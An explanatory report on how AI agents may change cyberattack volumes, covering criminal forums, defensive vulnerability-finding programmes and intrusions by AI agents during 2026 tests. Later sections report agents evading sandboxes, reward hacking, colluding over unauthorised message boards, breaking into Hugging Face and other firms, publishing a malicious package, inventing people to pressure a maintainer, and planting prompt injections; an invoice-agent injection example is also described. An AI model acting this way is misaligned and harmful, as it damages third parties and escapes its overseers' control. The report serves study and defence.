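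Criminals worry about AI tools too. Schneier (2026), in *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI*, reproduces the abstract of a study of more than 160 forum conversations over seven months, which found that criminals doubted whether AI works and were unsure how it would affect their profits and security. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* covers research co-written by the criminologist Benoît Dupont, apparently the same study. Many of the products on sale resold access to a mainstream model with a jailbreak added. Buyers argued about quality and feared that the service was logging what they typed.

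Open forums don't show what happens in closed groups, established gangs or intelligence agencies. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but argue that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody would have started selling the methods on the forums. That is a reasonable inference about ordinary criminals, but the forums provide almost no evidence about states.

### Agents in the later steps, and attacks that need no payout

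AI could also take over some of the 40% of the work that the bottleneck calculation leaves to humans. The forum research suggests that AI helps most with fake profiles, persuasive messages and conversations with victims, which are closer to extortion than to hacking. Help Net Security mentions sellers who advertised AI systems that would place fraudulent calls and deal with the victims. Sundriyal and colleagues expect that if AI ever finds substantial operational use in the fraud communities they studied, it will appear first in laundering. If agents did half of that 40% at the same speed as their other work, output would rise 4.2-fold instead of 2.3-fold.

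Thieves can use some of what they steal without turning it into cash. Herley considered most passwords other than bank passwords worthless, but he was writing before anyone could steal access to a language model. A thief can use a stolen AI key at once, without a money mule or a buyer. The thieves who used METR's key got the full benefit of the service this way.

Most of the argument doesn't apply to attackers who don't want money. As Herley notes, an intruder with non-financial aims has often finished once he gets in. A saboteur needs to do damage, and a spy needs information. A spy agency's backlog of unread documents is probably the weakest of the proposed bottlenecks, because language models are especially good at reading, translating and summarising text. Choosing targets is a firmer limit, since it depends on how much risk a government will accept, and making hacking easier doesn't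 reduce the risk of retaliation.

### The sceptical case after autumn 2026

Later events have weakened the argument from the missing market more than the others. The Cambridge data ended on 10 July 2026, shortly before ARTEX appeared. By November, ARTEX had spread widely and had a commercial version, and an underground seller was offering MONST3R-AI. Even allowing for use by authorised testers and exaggeration by sellers, this is the kind of trade that Hughes and colleagues said they would expect to see if AI were disrupting cybercrime.

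Owners of neglected systems can no longer rely on attackers being too busy to target them, either. The victims of the React2Shell campaign had the sort of weakness that many people used to leave unfixed without being attacked.

The limits on payouts have held up better. Identity checks stopped an ARTEX campaign's deepfakes, and the same checks protect cryptocurrency exchanges, where criminals often need accounts to move money. The 50,000 credentials stolen through React2Shell also do not amount to 50,000 thefts of money. For crimes that depend on a payout, a two- to fourfold rise in completed crimes seems easier to defend than a 20-fold one, at least while people still do most of the negotiating and laundering. That range is based on assumed shares of the work, so better data could change it substantially.

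Florêncio and Herley also expect attackers to copy methods that pay and abandon those that don't. If most of the autumn's agent-run attacks earn nothing, any surge should fade as criminals lose interest. Stolen model access could delay this, because attackers who aren't paying for tokens can afford to keep failing.

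## The case that defenders will gain more than attackers

A surge in attacks could also fade because the attacks stop working. Defenders can run the same AI models as attackers and test their own systems before anyone attacks them. The maker of a program can then fix a flaw for every user with one update. People who expect AI to favour defenders mostly accept that agents will cause more attacks for a while, but they think the rise will end once defenders have dealt with the flaws AI can find.

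### The value of owning the system

The NCSC takes this view, even though its head has warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. In its 2026 annual review, the agency wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", Martin reports. The agency reasons that defenders own or run the network, so they can put sensors in it, change it, and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. At the parts supplier, an intruder has to work out what the old web server connects to, while the IT manager could look it up or switch the server off.

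The NCSC added that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on "clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption". The supplier has none of these, and nobody has looked at its server since the spring, so it has the advantage only in theory.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from the opposite premise, that attackers have historically had the structural advantages because a defender has to secure everything and an attacker only has to succeed once. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters more depends on how much of the network defenders can check. In the earlier example of a company with 40 neglected systems, an attacker who tried them all had a 55% chance of finding a way in. If the company makes half of the systems perfectly safe and ignores the rest, the attacker's chance is still 33%. If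 it uses agents to check all 40 and cuts the risk from each by nine-tenths, the chance falls to 8%. Cheap agents that can check every system are as useful to the company as they are to the attacker.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine published arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one. Lohn's institution, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, published a version that concludes there is "no single answer" because attackers and defenders have too many different goals and too many ways to reach them. CSET does expect some of AI's effects to be predictable. The strongest defensive argument concerns the supply of software flaws.

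### Using up the flaws

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find vulnerabilities, but only defenders remove them. In an interview with Google Cloud, the security writer Bruce Schneier said that once defenders fix flaws, "they're gone forever". He expects an arms race lasting several years. He imagines that developers will later add AI that finds flaws to the tools that turn source code into working programs, so that most bugs never reach users.

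This depletion argument holds only if the supply of flaws is small enough for fixes to reduce it noticeably, and if defenders find the same flaws that attackers would have found.

A hypothetical program has 100 flaws, and attackers' tools can find 30 of them. Defenders search first and fix 50. If everyone finds the easy flaws first, those 50 include all 30, and the attackers have nothing left. If the two searches are independent, defenders remove only 15 of the 30 on average. If attackers look in places that defenders ignore, all 30 remain.

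When people searched for flaws without AI, different searchers seem to have found few of the same ones. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders would discover only about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. AI could increase this overlap, because attackers and defenders use many of the same models. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, an account of tests on British government code, reports that many leading and near-leading models scan code about equally well when set up properly. But models with equal scores may still find different flaws, and nobody seems to have published a good measure of how much their findings overlap.

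Defenders and attackers appear to have found the same flaw at least once. In July 2025, Google announced that its bug-finding agent Big Sleep had identified a vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program. According to Google, only attackers had known about the flaw, and they were preparing to use it.

The other requirement, a limited supply of flaws, is the subject of an older dispute. Eric Rescorla asked in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004) whether finding vulnerabilities had made software safer. If it had, people should have found fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it aged. He looked at vulnerability records for several operating systems and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. A constant rate would mean the supply was so large that fixes hardly reduced it. A fix would then prevent harm only if a criminal would otherwise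 have found that particular flaw, while announcing the fix would reveal the flaw to every criminal.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter found some depletion of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers care unusually strongly about security. *Milk or Wine* (2006) traced 140 vulnerabilities in the system over seven and a half years. Discoveries of flaws that had been in the code from the start of the period became significantly less frequent. But people took more than two and a half years to report even half of those that were eventually found.

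Both studies measured human searchers, who could find only a few flaws a year. If a program has 1,000 flaws and people fix ten a year, researchers won't notice the supply shrinking, but it is no longer practically endless if AI finds 500 in a year. AI therefore weakens Rescorla's doubt but doesn't settle it, because better models may also find kinds of flaws that nobody knew to look for.

Even fixing every flaw in the code would not stop employees from falling for fake messages or reusing stolen passwords. According to the RUSI commentary, if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage is likely to shift to areas where people still add something to AI, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment, and insiders.

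### New code and old machines

Programs also change. Developers add new code every month, and some of it contains new flaws. If they introduce n flaws a month, and someone finds and fixes a fraction f of the existing ones, then

**flaws next month = flaws this month × (1 − f) + n**

The number settles where the flaws that arrive equal the flaws that leave, at n/f. With ten new flaws a month and a 5% rate of fixing, that is 200. The table starts there and shows what happens if AI speeds up fixing, if faster coding with AI doubles the number of new flaws, or both:

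| | Start | After 6 months | After a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Fixing rises to 20% a month | 200 | 89 | 60 | 50 |
| New flaws double | 200 | 253 | 292 | 400 |
| Both | 200 | 126 | 107 | 100 |

New code keeps adding flaws, so defenders can never finish, but the depletion argument still holds provided that fixing speeds up more than the supply of new flaws.

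Machines that nobody updates are a worse problem. A server that stays on its original version keeps all 200 of its flaws. After a year, developers would have fixed 92 of them in newer versions at the old rate, or 186 at the faster rate, and would usually have published the fixes. Faster fixing therefore lets attackers look up more of this server's flaws. How quickly they would exploit those flaws is a separate question, but the servers compromised through React2Shell a year after its disclosure had not been updated either.

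A software maker can fix a flaw "once for everyone" only if it also runs the software, as with a web service, or if devices install updates automatically. Otherwise every owner has to install the fix. Martin writes that Horne blamed the neglect on years of "doing tech on the cheap", with organisations keeping obsolete systems and putting off upgrades to save money, and that the government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products.

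### Project Glasswing and the queue for patches

The largest known attempt to put depletion into practice is Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so they could search important software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an extension to about 150 more organisations in June.

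Fixing the vulnerabilities went more slowly. Much of the world's software depends on open-source code, which anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those findings, about 6%, had confirmed patches, according to the industry body Cloud Security Alliance. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, an article reposted on longform.social reports. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports from others. Anthropic wrote that progress used to depend on how fast people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them.

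In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims. He also disputed that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Timing may explain at least part of the low number, because the patches were counted barely six weeks after the launch and security researchers commonly give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

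Maintainers also seem to have patched the dangerous flaws first. The reposted article counts high and critical flaws separately. Anthropic had disclosed 530 of them, and maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. If both sets of figures cover the same disclosures, maintainers had patched only about 2% of the less serious flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance also compares the 97 patches with all 10,000 discoveries and gets a rate below 1%, which is misleadingly low because the 97 exclude any flaws the partners fixed in their own products.

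Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that Anthropic did not update its public list of disclosures between 22 May and shortly before the project's five-month mark. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which keeps one of the two KEV lists. Until there is a full count of fixes, Glasswing is good evidence that AI can find many flaws but weak evidence that it reduces the number that remain. In the formula above, f is the rate of fixing, so a flaw that has been reported but not fixed still counts towards the total.

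### Agents that write the fix

If patching is the slow step, AI might do that too. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched 54 million lines of code without human help. The organisers had planted 70 vulnerabilities, of which the systems found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11.

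Google announced in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. Human researchers reviewed each patch before submitting it, so the agent sped up writing fixes more than approving them.

Companies have since brought out more products of this kind. Microsoft let some US agencies preview MDASH, which uses teams of agents to find flaws and then test whether attackers could exploit them, according to *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced a model for discovering and patching vulnerabilities, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026).

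### Britain's search of its own code

In Project DROMOS, the British government looked for flaws in its own code, so it could fix the ones it found. The project's two pilots examined 548 code repositories (stores of a program's source code) belonging to 18 departments. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports 1,352 findings, or about two and a half per repository. Officials said they had fixed all the critical flaws and seen no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 1,352. The government hasn't published how many were critical, or how many of the others remain unfixed.

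The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's tests appear to have been the first of these pilots, though its account doesn't use the name DROMOS. Over a month, teams from nine organisations made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or £32 per finding. That figure excludes the cost of staff, who did a lot of the work. One team passed each repository through six AI stages, each challenging the previous one's results, and a person then checked every line. The agents produced possible findings far faster than people could confirm them. Some of the 407 were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had covered in another way.

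All the code in that first test was public, so a hostile government could have run the same search with a similar model for roughly the same £13,000. But officials could fix what they found, and they apparently found it before attackers did. They planned to search private code next, where they would also be able to see more than an attacker could.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models, tried something similar on its own cloud systems. In two weeks, AISI staff used a staging version, a copy for testing, to find and fix several real problems.

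The critical flaws in DROMOS had owners with the authority and staff to fix them, whereas Glasswing's reports on open-source software went to outsiders who were often short of time. This fits the NCSC's view that defenders have an advantage because they control their systems. It also suggests the advantage will be very uneven, since a government department can assign people to fix its code, while the parts supplier may have nobody to ask. The government has put another £24 million into the programme and will spend a further £70 million on a centre that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The centre could help firms like the supplier if someone acts on the results.

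### Why defenders can't automate as freely

The main objection comes from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who argued in September 2026 that AI would help attackers more for now and that AI-enabled attacks would therefore probably grow. His reasoning, which Martin (2026) sets out in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, starts from a saying by the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' are all political.

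An attacker's agent can tell whether it has succeeded by checking whether it got in or whether its malicious software contacted its operator. Automated systems do well with such clear signals because they can keep trying until they succeed. A defender's agent often has no equivalent signal. If it changes a firewall rule and nothing happens for a month, the rule may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack.

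Mistakes also do much more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack usually wastes only a few tokens, but a defensive action takes place on the live system that the company depends on, so a bad patch can cut off everyone who works from home, and a bad firewall rule can stop the company taking orders. If an attacker's agent takes 1,000 actions a year and 995 fail, its owner still has five break-ins and may be very satisfied. A defender's agent that takes as many actions and gets only five wrong has caused five outages, and the company will probably replace it with a person.

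In July 2024, without any AI involved, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Even a justified precaution can interrupt a service. Chapman reports that officials took systems offline after a cyberattack affected Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026.

Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, because an error can be so damaging and success is so hard to measure. He adds that to some board members, an outage caused by a defender's mistake would look much like one caused by an attacker, except that they can call the defender to complain.

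The blame for a needless outage matters as much as the damage it does. Suppose an agent sees suspicious activity on a server and could disconnect it at once. A false alarm would cost £10,000 in lost business, and a real attack would cost £200,000 unless the agent acted. Disconnecting the server is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about 5%. But if fear of blame makes the manager in charge treat a false alarm as ten times worse, the chance has to exceed 33%, and the manager will reasonably want to investigate first. Some ARTEX intrusions reach privileged access in under three hours, so a decision the next morning would come too late to stop them.

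The objection is weaker for code than for live systems. An agent that finds a flaw can prove it by making the program fail. It can then check a patch by repeating the attack and running the program's ordinary tests, which is roughly how DARPA's contest scored its entries. An agent can also work on a copy of a system, like the one AISI used, where its mistakes harm nobody. Tests don't catch everything, and a copy is never quite the same as the original, but in this kind of work defenders can tell whether they have succeeded almost as clearly as attackers can.

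Chismon also distinguishes between kinds of defensive work. The NCSC's guidance suggests judging each automated action by its reach and impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is, and whether anyone can reverse it. Summarising reports about new threats is safe enough to start with. Blocking one login is easy to undo, while changing the settings on every server is not.

### Cyber Shield

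The NCSC is trying to solve the problem that Chismon describes. *Cyber Shield* (NCSC, 2026) describes Britain's programme of the same name "to build agentic detection, analysis and response". The agency will supply a platform and threat information. Security companies and open-source developers will build the agents, which will work inside organisations across the country. The first phase has £60 million and will focus on detecting and blocking attacks.

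The longer-term plan pairs "red" agents, which look for weaknesses as an attacker would, with "blue" agents, which defend against them. Computer Weekly reports that the agents might not always need a person to step in. Chismon considers that kind of independence unsafe today and says that making such actions safe enough is an unsolved problem. In October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its list of open research problems, apparently the research agenda he had promised. Cyber Shield is still a funded plan with no published results that could count for or against the defenders' case.

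AISI and the NCSC have jointly identified three defensive uses of AI: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The evidence from DROMOS and Glasswing concerns only the first use, and Chismon's objection applies mainly to the third. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says organisations can take steps now that will help them keep an advantage as models improve.

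### How long the rise would last

Chismon's warning and the annual review, which came only six weeks apart, are compatible if they describe different periods, though they seem to contradict each other. Chismon wrote that agentic defence was not ready to rely on "at the moment" and would take time, effort and research to build. Until then, he told organisations to keep improving their security in traditional ways. The annual review describes an advantage that comes from owning the system, but it makes the benefit conditional on investment and adoption that have mostly not happened yet. Horne's forecast of more incidents in the coming months also belongs to the earlier period. The word "remain" is harder to reconcile with this reading, because it implies that defenders are already ahead. Perhaps they are, in the sense that they could close most of the openings if they tried.

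The length of the first period depends on how fast defenders improve. Suppose agents permanently multiply attempts by five, while fixes reduce each attempt's chance of success. If that chance falls by 10% a month, break-ins return to their old level after about 15 months. If it falls by 3% a month, they take almost four and a half years. An agency planning its staffing would need to know which to expect, even though either rise could be called temporary.

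Break-ins might also never return to their old level. If 30% of them used to come through systems that nobody will ever update, five times as many attempts would leave break-ins at one and a half times their old number, even after defenders had fixed everything else. The rise would disappear completely only if these neglected systems had accounted for less than a fifth of the original break-ins, or if their owners switched them off.

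## The case that ordinary AI agents will cause attacks of their own

Companies give agents everyday work, such as answering customers, writing software and checking invoices, and this could add intrusions even if the number of criminals stays the same. Forecasts of a lasting rise in attacks and of a temporary one both assume that a person decides to attack. But an agent on a legitimate task might break into a system its user never meant it to touch. An outsider might hijack an agent by planting instructions in text it reads. Thieves can also steal the accounts and access keys that companies give their agents.

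Hijacking and key theft still need a criminal, who gains more targets or a better chance of success. Accidental intrusions need a new term in the identity:

**intrusions = (attackers × targets tried per attacker × chance of success) + (agent tasks × chance that a task leads to an intrusion)**

Most of the evidence that the new term is above zero comes from tests of AI models in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

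In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software, and used the service to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

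OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring system would also check how they got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got the flags, so the attack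 could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI blames the attack on four behaviours: cheating to get a higher score (known as reward hacking), persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. Not every agent joined in, and some left the message board after calling the attack unethical.

OpenAI also made mistakes. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant those observations were. The company had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

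### Intrusions during other tests

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that AI agents broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The company later found a seventh such run, from January 2026. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises used in all seven. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

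In the strangest case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.

Irregular's tests led to similar intrusions by other developers' models. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini got into three companies in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, then stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. OpenAI (2026) describes a model that exploited a real website because the site's address matched the fictional target's name. Meta's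 Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability at another organisation, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Mann adds in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed the victim's internal systems.

These cases cannot be treated as independent, and their victims cannot simply be added up. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real organisation, so some of their models may have attacked the same organisation in the same exercise. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures make a pattern more plausible, but several describe incidents that resulted from one tester's mistake.

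The mistake explains how the models got online, but not why they kept going. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because Claude's written reasoning described the real internet as a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

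Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions would have helped with Opus 4.7, but perhaps not with Mythos 5.

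The AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* says that 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Of the 19 actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

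### Hijacking an agent through what it reads

An agent receives both its user's instructions and the material it works on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. Suppose the parts supplier uses an agent to process invoices that arrive by email. A criminal sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to forward the customer list. If the agent follows it, the criminal has stolen the list without breaking into anything, because the agent already had permission to read it.

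The invoice agent can access private data, reads untrusted text, and can send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls a "lethal trifecta".

Researchers regularly find such weaknesses. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) covers three in Google's products, all since fixed. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Noma found another, also since fixed, and that researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on Claude and ChatGPT. None of these demonstrations involved real victims.

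In August 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 cases of prompt injection. The attacks hijacked the agent 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% of the time with them. That November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a different test. Even 1% could matter, because one web page can reach many agents. At that rate, if 1,000 agents read a page with planted instructions, about ten would follow them.

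These rates apply only to agents that encounter an attack, and nobody seems to know how often that happens. Known hijackings of real victims are much rarer than demonstrations. In February 2026, an attacker released an unauthorised version of the AI coding tool Cline that installed another AI agent on users' machines. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. The security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that planted text could hijack the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports and expose the keys for publishing new versions. Khan said the attacker had used this method.

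Agents can also try to hijack each other. In AISI's test, one agent planted malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them.

### Agents' accounts and keys

An agent that books deliveries or updates customer records needs an account or access key for each system it uses. The FBI warns that attackers are taking over such non-human accounts, whose activity blends in with normal business. An employee may notice a strange login to their own account, but often nobody is watching an agent's account.

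In August 2025, thieves used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat tool for company websites, to take data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that the thefts might affect more than 700 organisations. A person had to plan the theft, but Drift's connections to so many companies greatly increased the amount of data one theft could yield.

METR (2026) says the key that thieves used gave access only to public models, and it believes nobody reached sensitive information. Two months later, in May 2026, METR saw attackers systematically probe its public systems and try unsuccessfully to reach internal data.

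Unprotected keys also make accidental intrusions more likely. OpenAI's agents used publicly exposed credentials while breaking into Hugging Face. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, according to OpenAI.

### How many accidental intrusions?

Imagine 10 million agents in ordinary use, each doing 100 tasks a month, with one unauthorised intrusion for every 100 million tasks:

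**10,000,000 × 100 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10 intrusions a month**

If agents carried out 12 billion tasks a year and caused one intrusion per 100 million tasks, there would be 120 intrusions a year worldwide. These would be hard to notice, since Britain's NCSC alone received 1,831 reports of attacks in a year. At one intrusion per million tasks, there would be 12,000 a year, enough to affect national statistics if victims noticed them.

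All three inputs are invented. Nobody has a reliable count of agents that can reach outside systems, or of the tasks they do, and the intrusion rate is the least certain of all. The 2026 tests provide some real rates, but they differ enormously:

| Runs examined | Number | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate | Implied total per billion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 | 82 million |
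| Anthropic's first review of hacking tests | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 43,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, runs flagged for closer review | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million | 760 |
| Anthropic's wider search, all runs | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million | 15 |

The last column shows why a rate from hacking tests should not be applied to office work. AISI's figure also includes failed attempts. The bottom row does not confirm the invented rate, although the two happen to be close. Anthropic's wider search included training exercises and logs from agents working under other agents, and many of these runs probably had no way to reach an outside system. The third row counts only runs with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and its rate is about 50 times as high.

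A rate this low is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 100 million, someone would have to check about 300 million ordinary tasks and find no intrusions. AI companies may have enough records to do this, but privacy rules and contracts with customers could limit what they can examine.

Hijackings need a separate estimate. If one task in 100,000 exposed an agent to planted instructions and 1% of those attacks worked, a billion tasks a month would produce 100 hijackings, ten times the number of accidental intrusions in the example. The exposure rate is again a guess, and many hijacked agents would lack the permissions to do harm.

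### Why ordinary work may be safer

The strongest evidence for accidental intrusions comes from tests in which agents were told to hack something, usually with safeguards switched off. An agent that handles invoices isn't given that instruction. Anthropic considers such intrusions unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

Safeguards also make a large difference. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. In the example, a 100-fold reduction would leave about one intrusion every ten months. But people who run open-weight models choose their own safeguards, and OpenAI expects such models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

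Ordinary work, like the tests, includes some tasks that are impossible as set. At the parts supplier, an agent might have to match an invoice to an order that exists only in a customer's private system. If it finds the customer's password in an old email and logs in, it has made an unauthorised intrusion without any special hacking skill. Martin notes that most of the models in the summer's incidents also used basic means, including exposed credentials.

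Agents appear to overstep their permissions at work, but the examples are weak evidence that they break into outside systems. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an engineer who exposed user data by following an agent's advice. It also cites a survey by SailPoint, which sells access-control software, in which 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed unauthorised systems. Many of those systems may have belonged to the respondents' own companies. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour by agents at the major AI companies, but misbehaviour covers much more than intrusion.

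Companies can limit the damage by narrowing what an agent may do. The FBI recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived ones that work only for a specific task. It also recommends that a system that reads untrusted text be unable to make payments, change records or alter settings without human approval. With these limits, the supplier's invoice agent could still follow a hidden instruction, but it could not pay the criminal by itself. Stopping it from leaking the customer list would require removing its access to the list or its ability to message strangers.

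These limits make agents slower and less convenient to use. If a person has to approve every payment, the agent saves less work, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. A company's most useful agents are therefore likely to have the broadest permissions.

### Does an accident count as an attack?

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and the case was likely to raise questions about liability.

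The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies only if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. An agent cannot stand trial, and a developer who did not intend or expect the intrusion may not have committed an offence under either law. The victim could still sue for negligence, which does not require intent. The law is less clear about someone who keeps running an agent after learning that it breaks into computers.

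"Hostile action" is an ambiguous test for attack statistics, because it could refer to the attacker's purpose or to what happened to the victim. Hugging Face had to find the intruder, contain it and replace credentials regardless of what OpenAI intended. The simplest solution is to count every unauthorised access as an intrusion and record the intent separately when known.

Some accidental intrusions will go uncounted. When Anthropic published its July review, it had reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

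## How far AI agents get without human help

All sides of the argument assume that an AI agent can carry out much of an intrusion by itself. Researchers can test this directly, because they see every step an agent takes in a network they built. Real attacks are better evidence of what criminals and spies achieve with agents, but outsiders learn only what a victim, an AI company or the police decide to publish.

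### Challenges, ranges and time horizons

The simplest test is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model has to find and use a weakness in one system to retrieve hidden text. Britain's AISI grades its challenges at four levels. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience in security, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Even a hard challenge tests only a few skills. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

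A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent receives a goal and has to plan and carry out the whole attack. In AISI's range The Last Ones, the agent has to steal data from a protected database on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so an agent that gets halfway still earns a score. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, and the designers built in a route to the goal.

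An agent's score also depends on how many tokens it can use, and an agent that fails may have run out of them. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing produced roughly the same amount of extra progress, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

A time horizon expresses a model's ability in human working time. Researchers give the model tasks that take people different lengths of time, then fit a curve such as

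**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is three hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 45-minute tasks and 20% of 12-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore three hours at 50% success and 45 minutes at 80%, which makes published figures easy to confuse.

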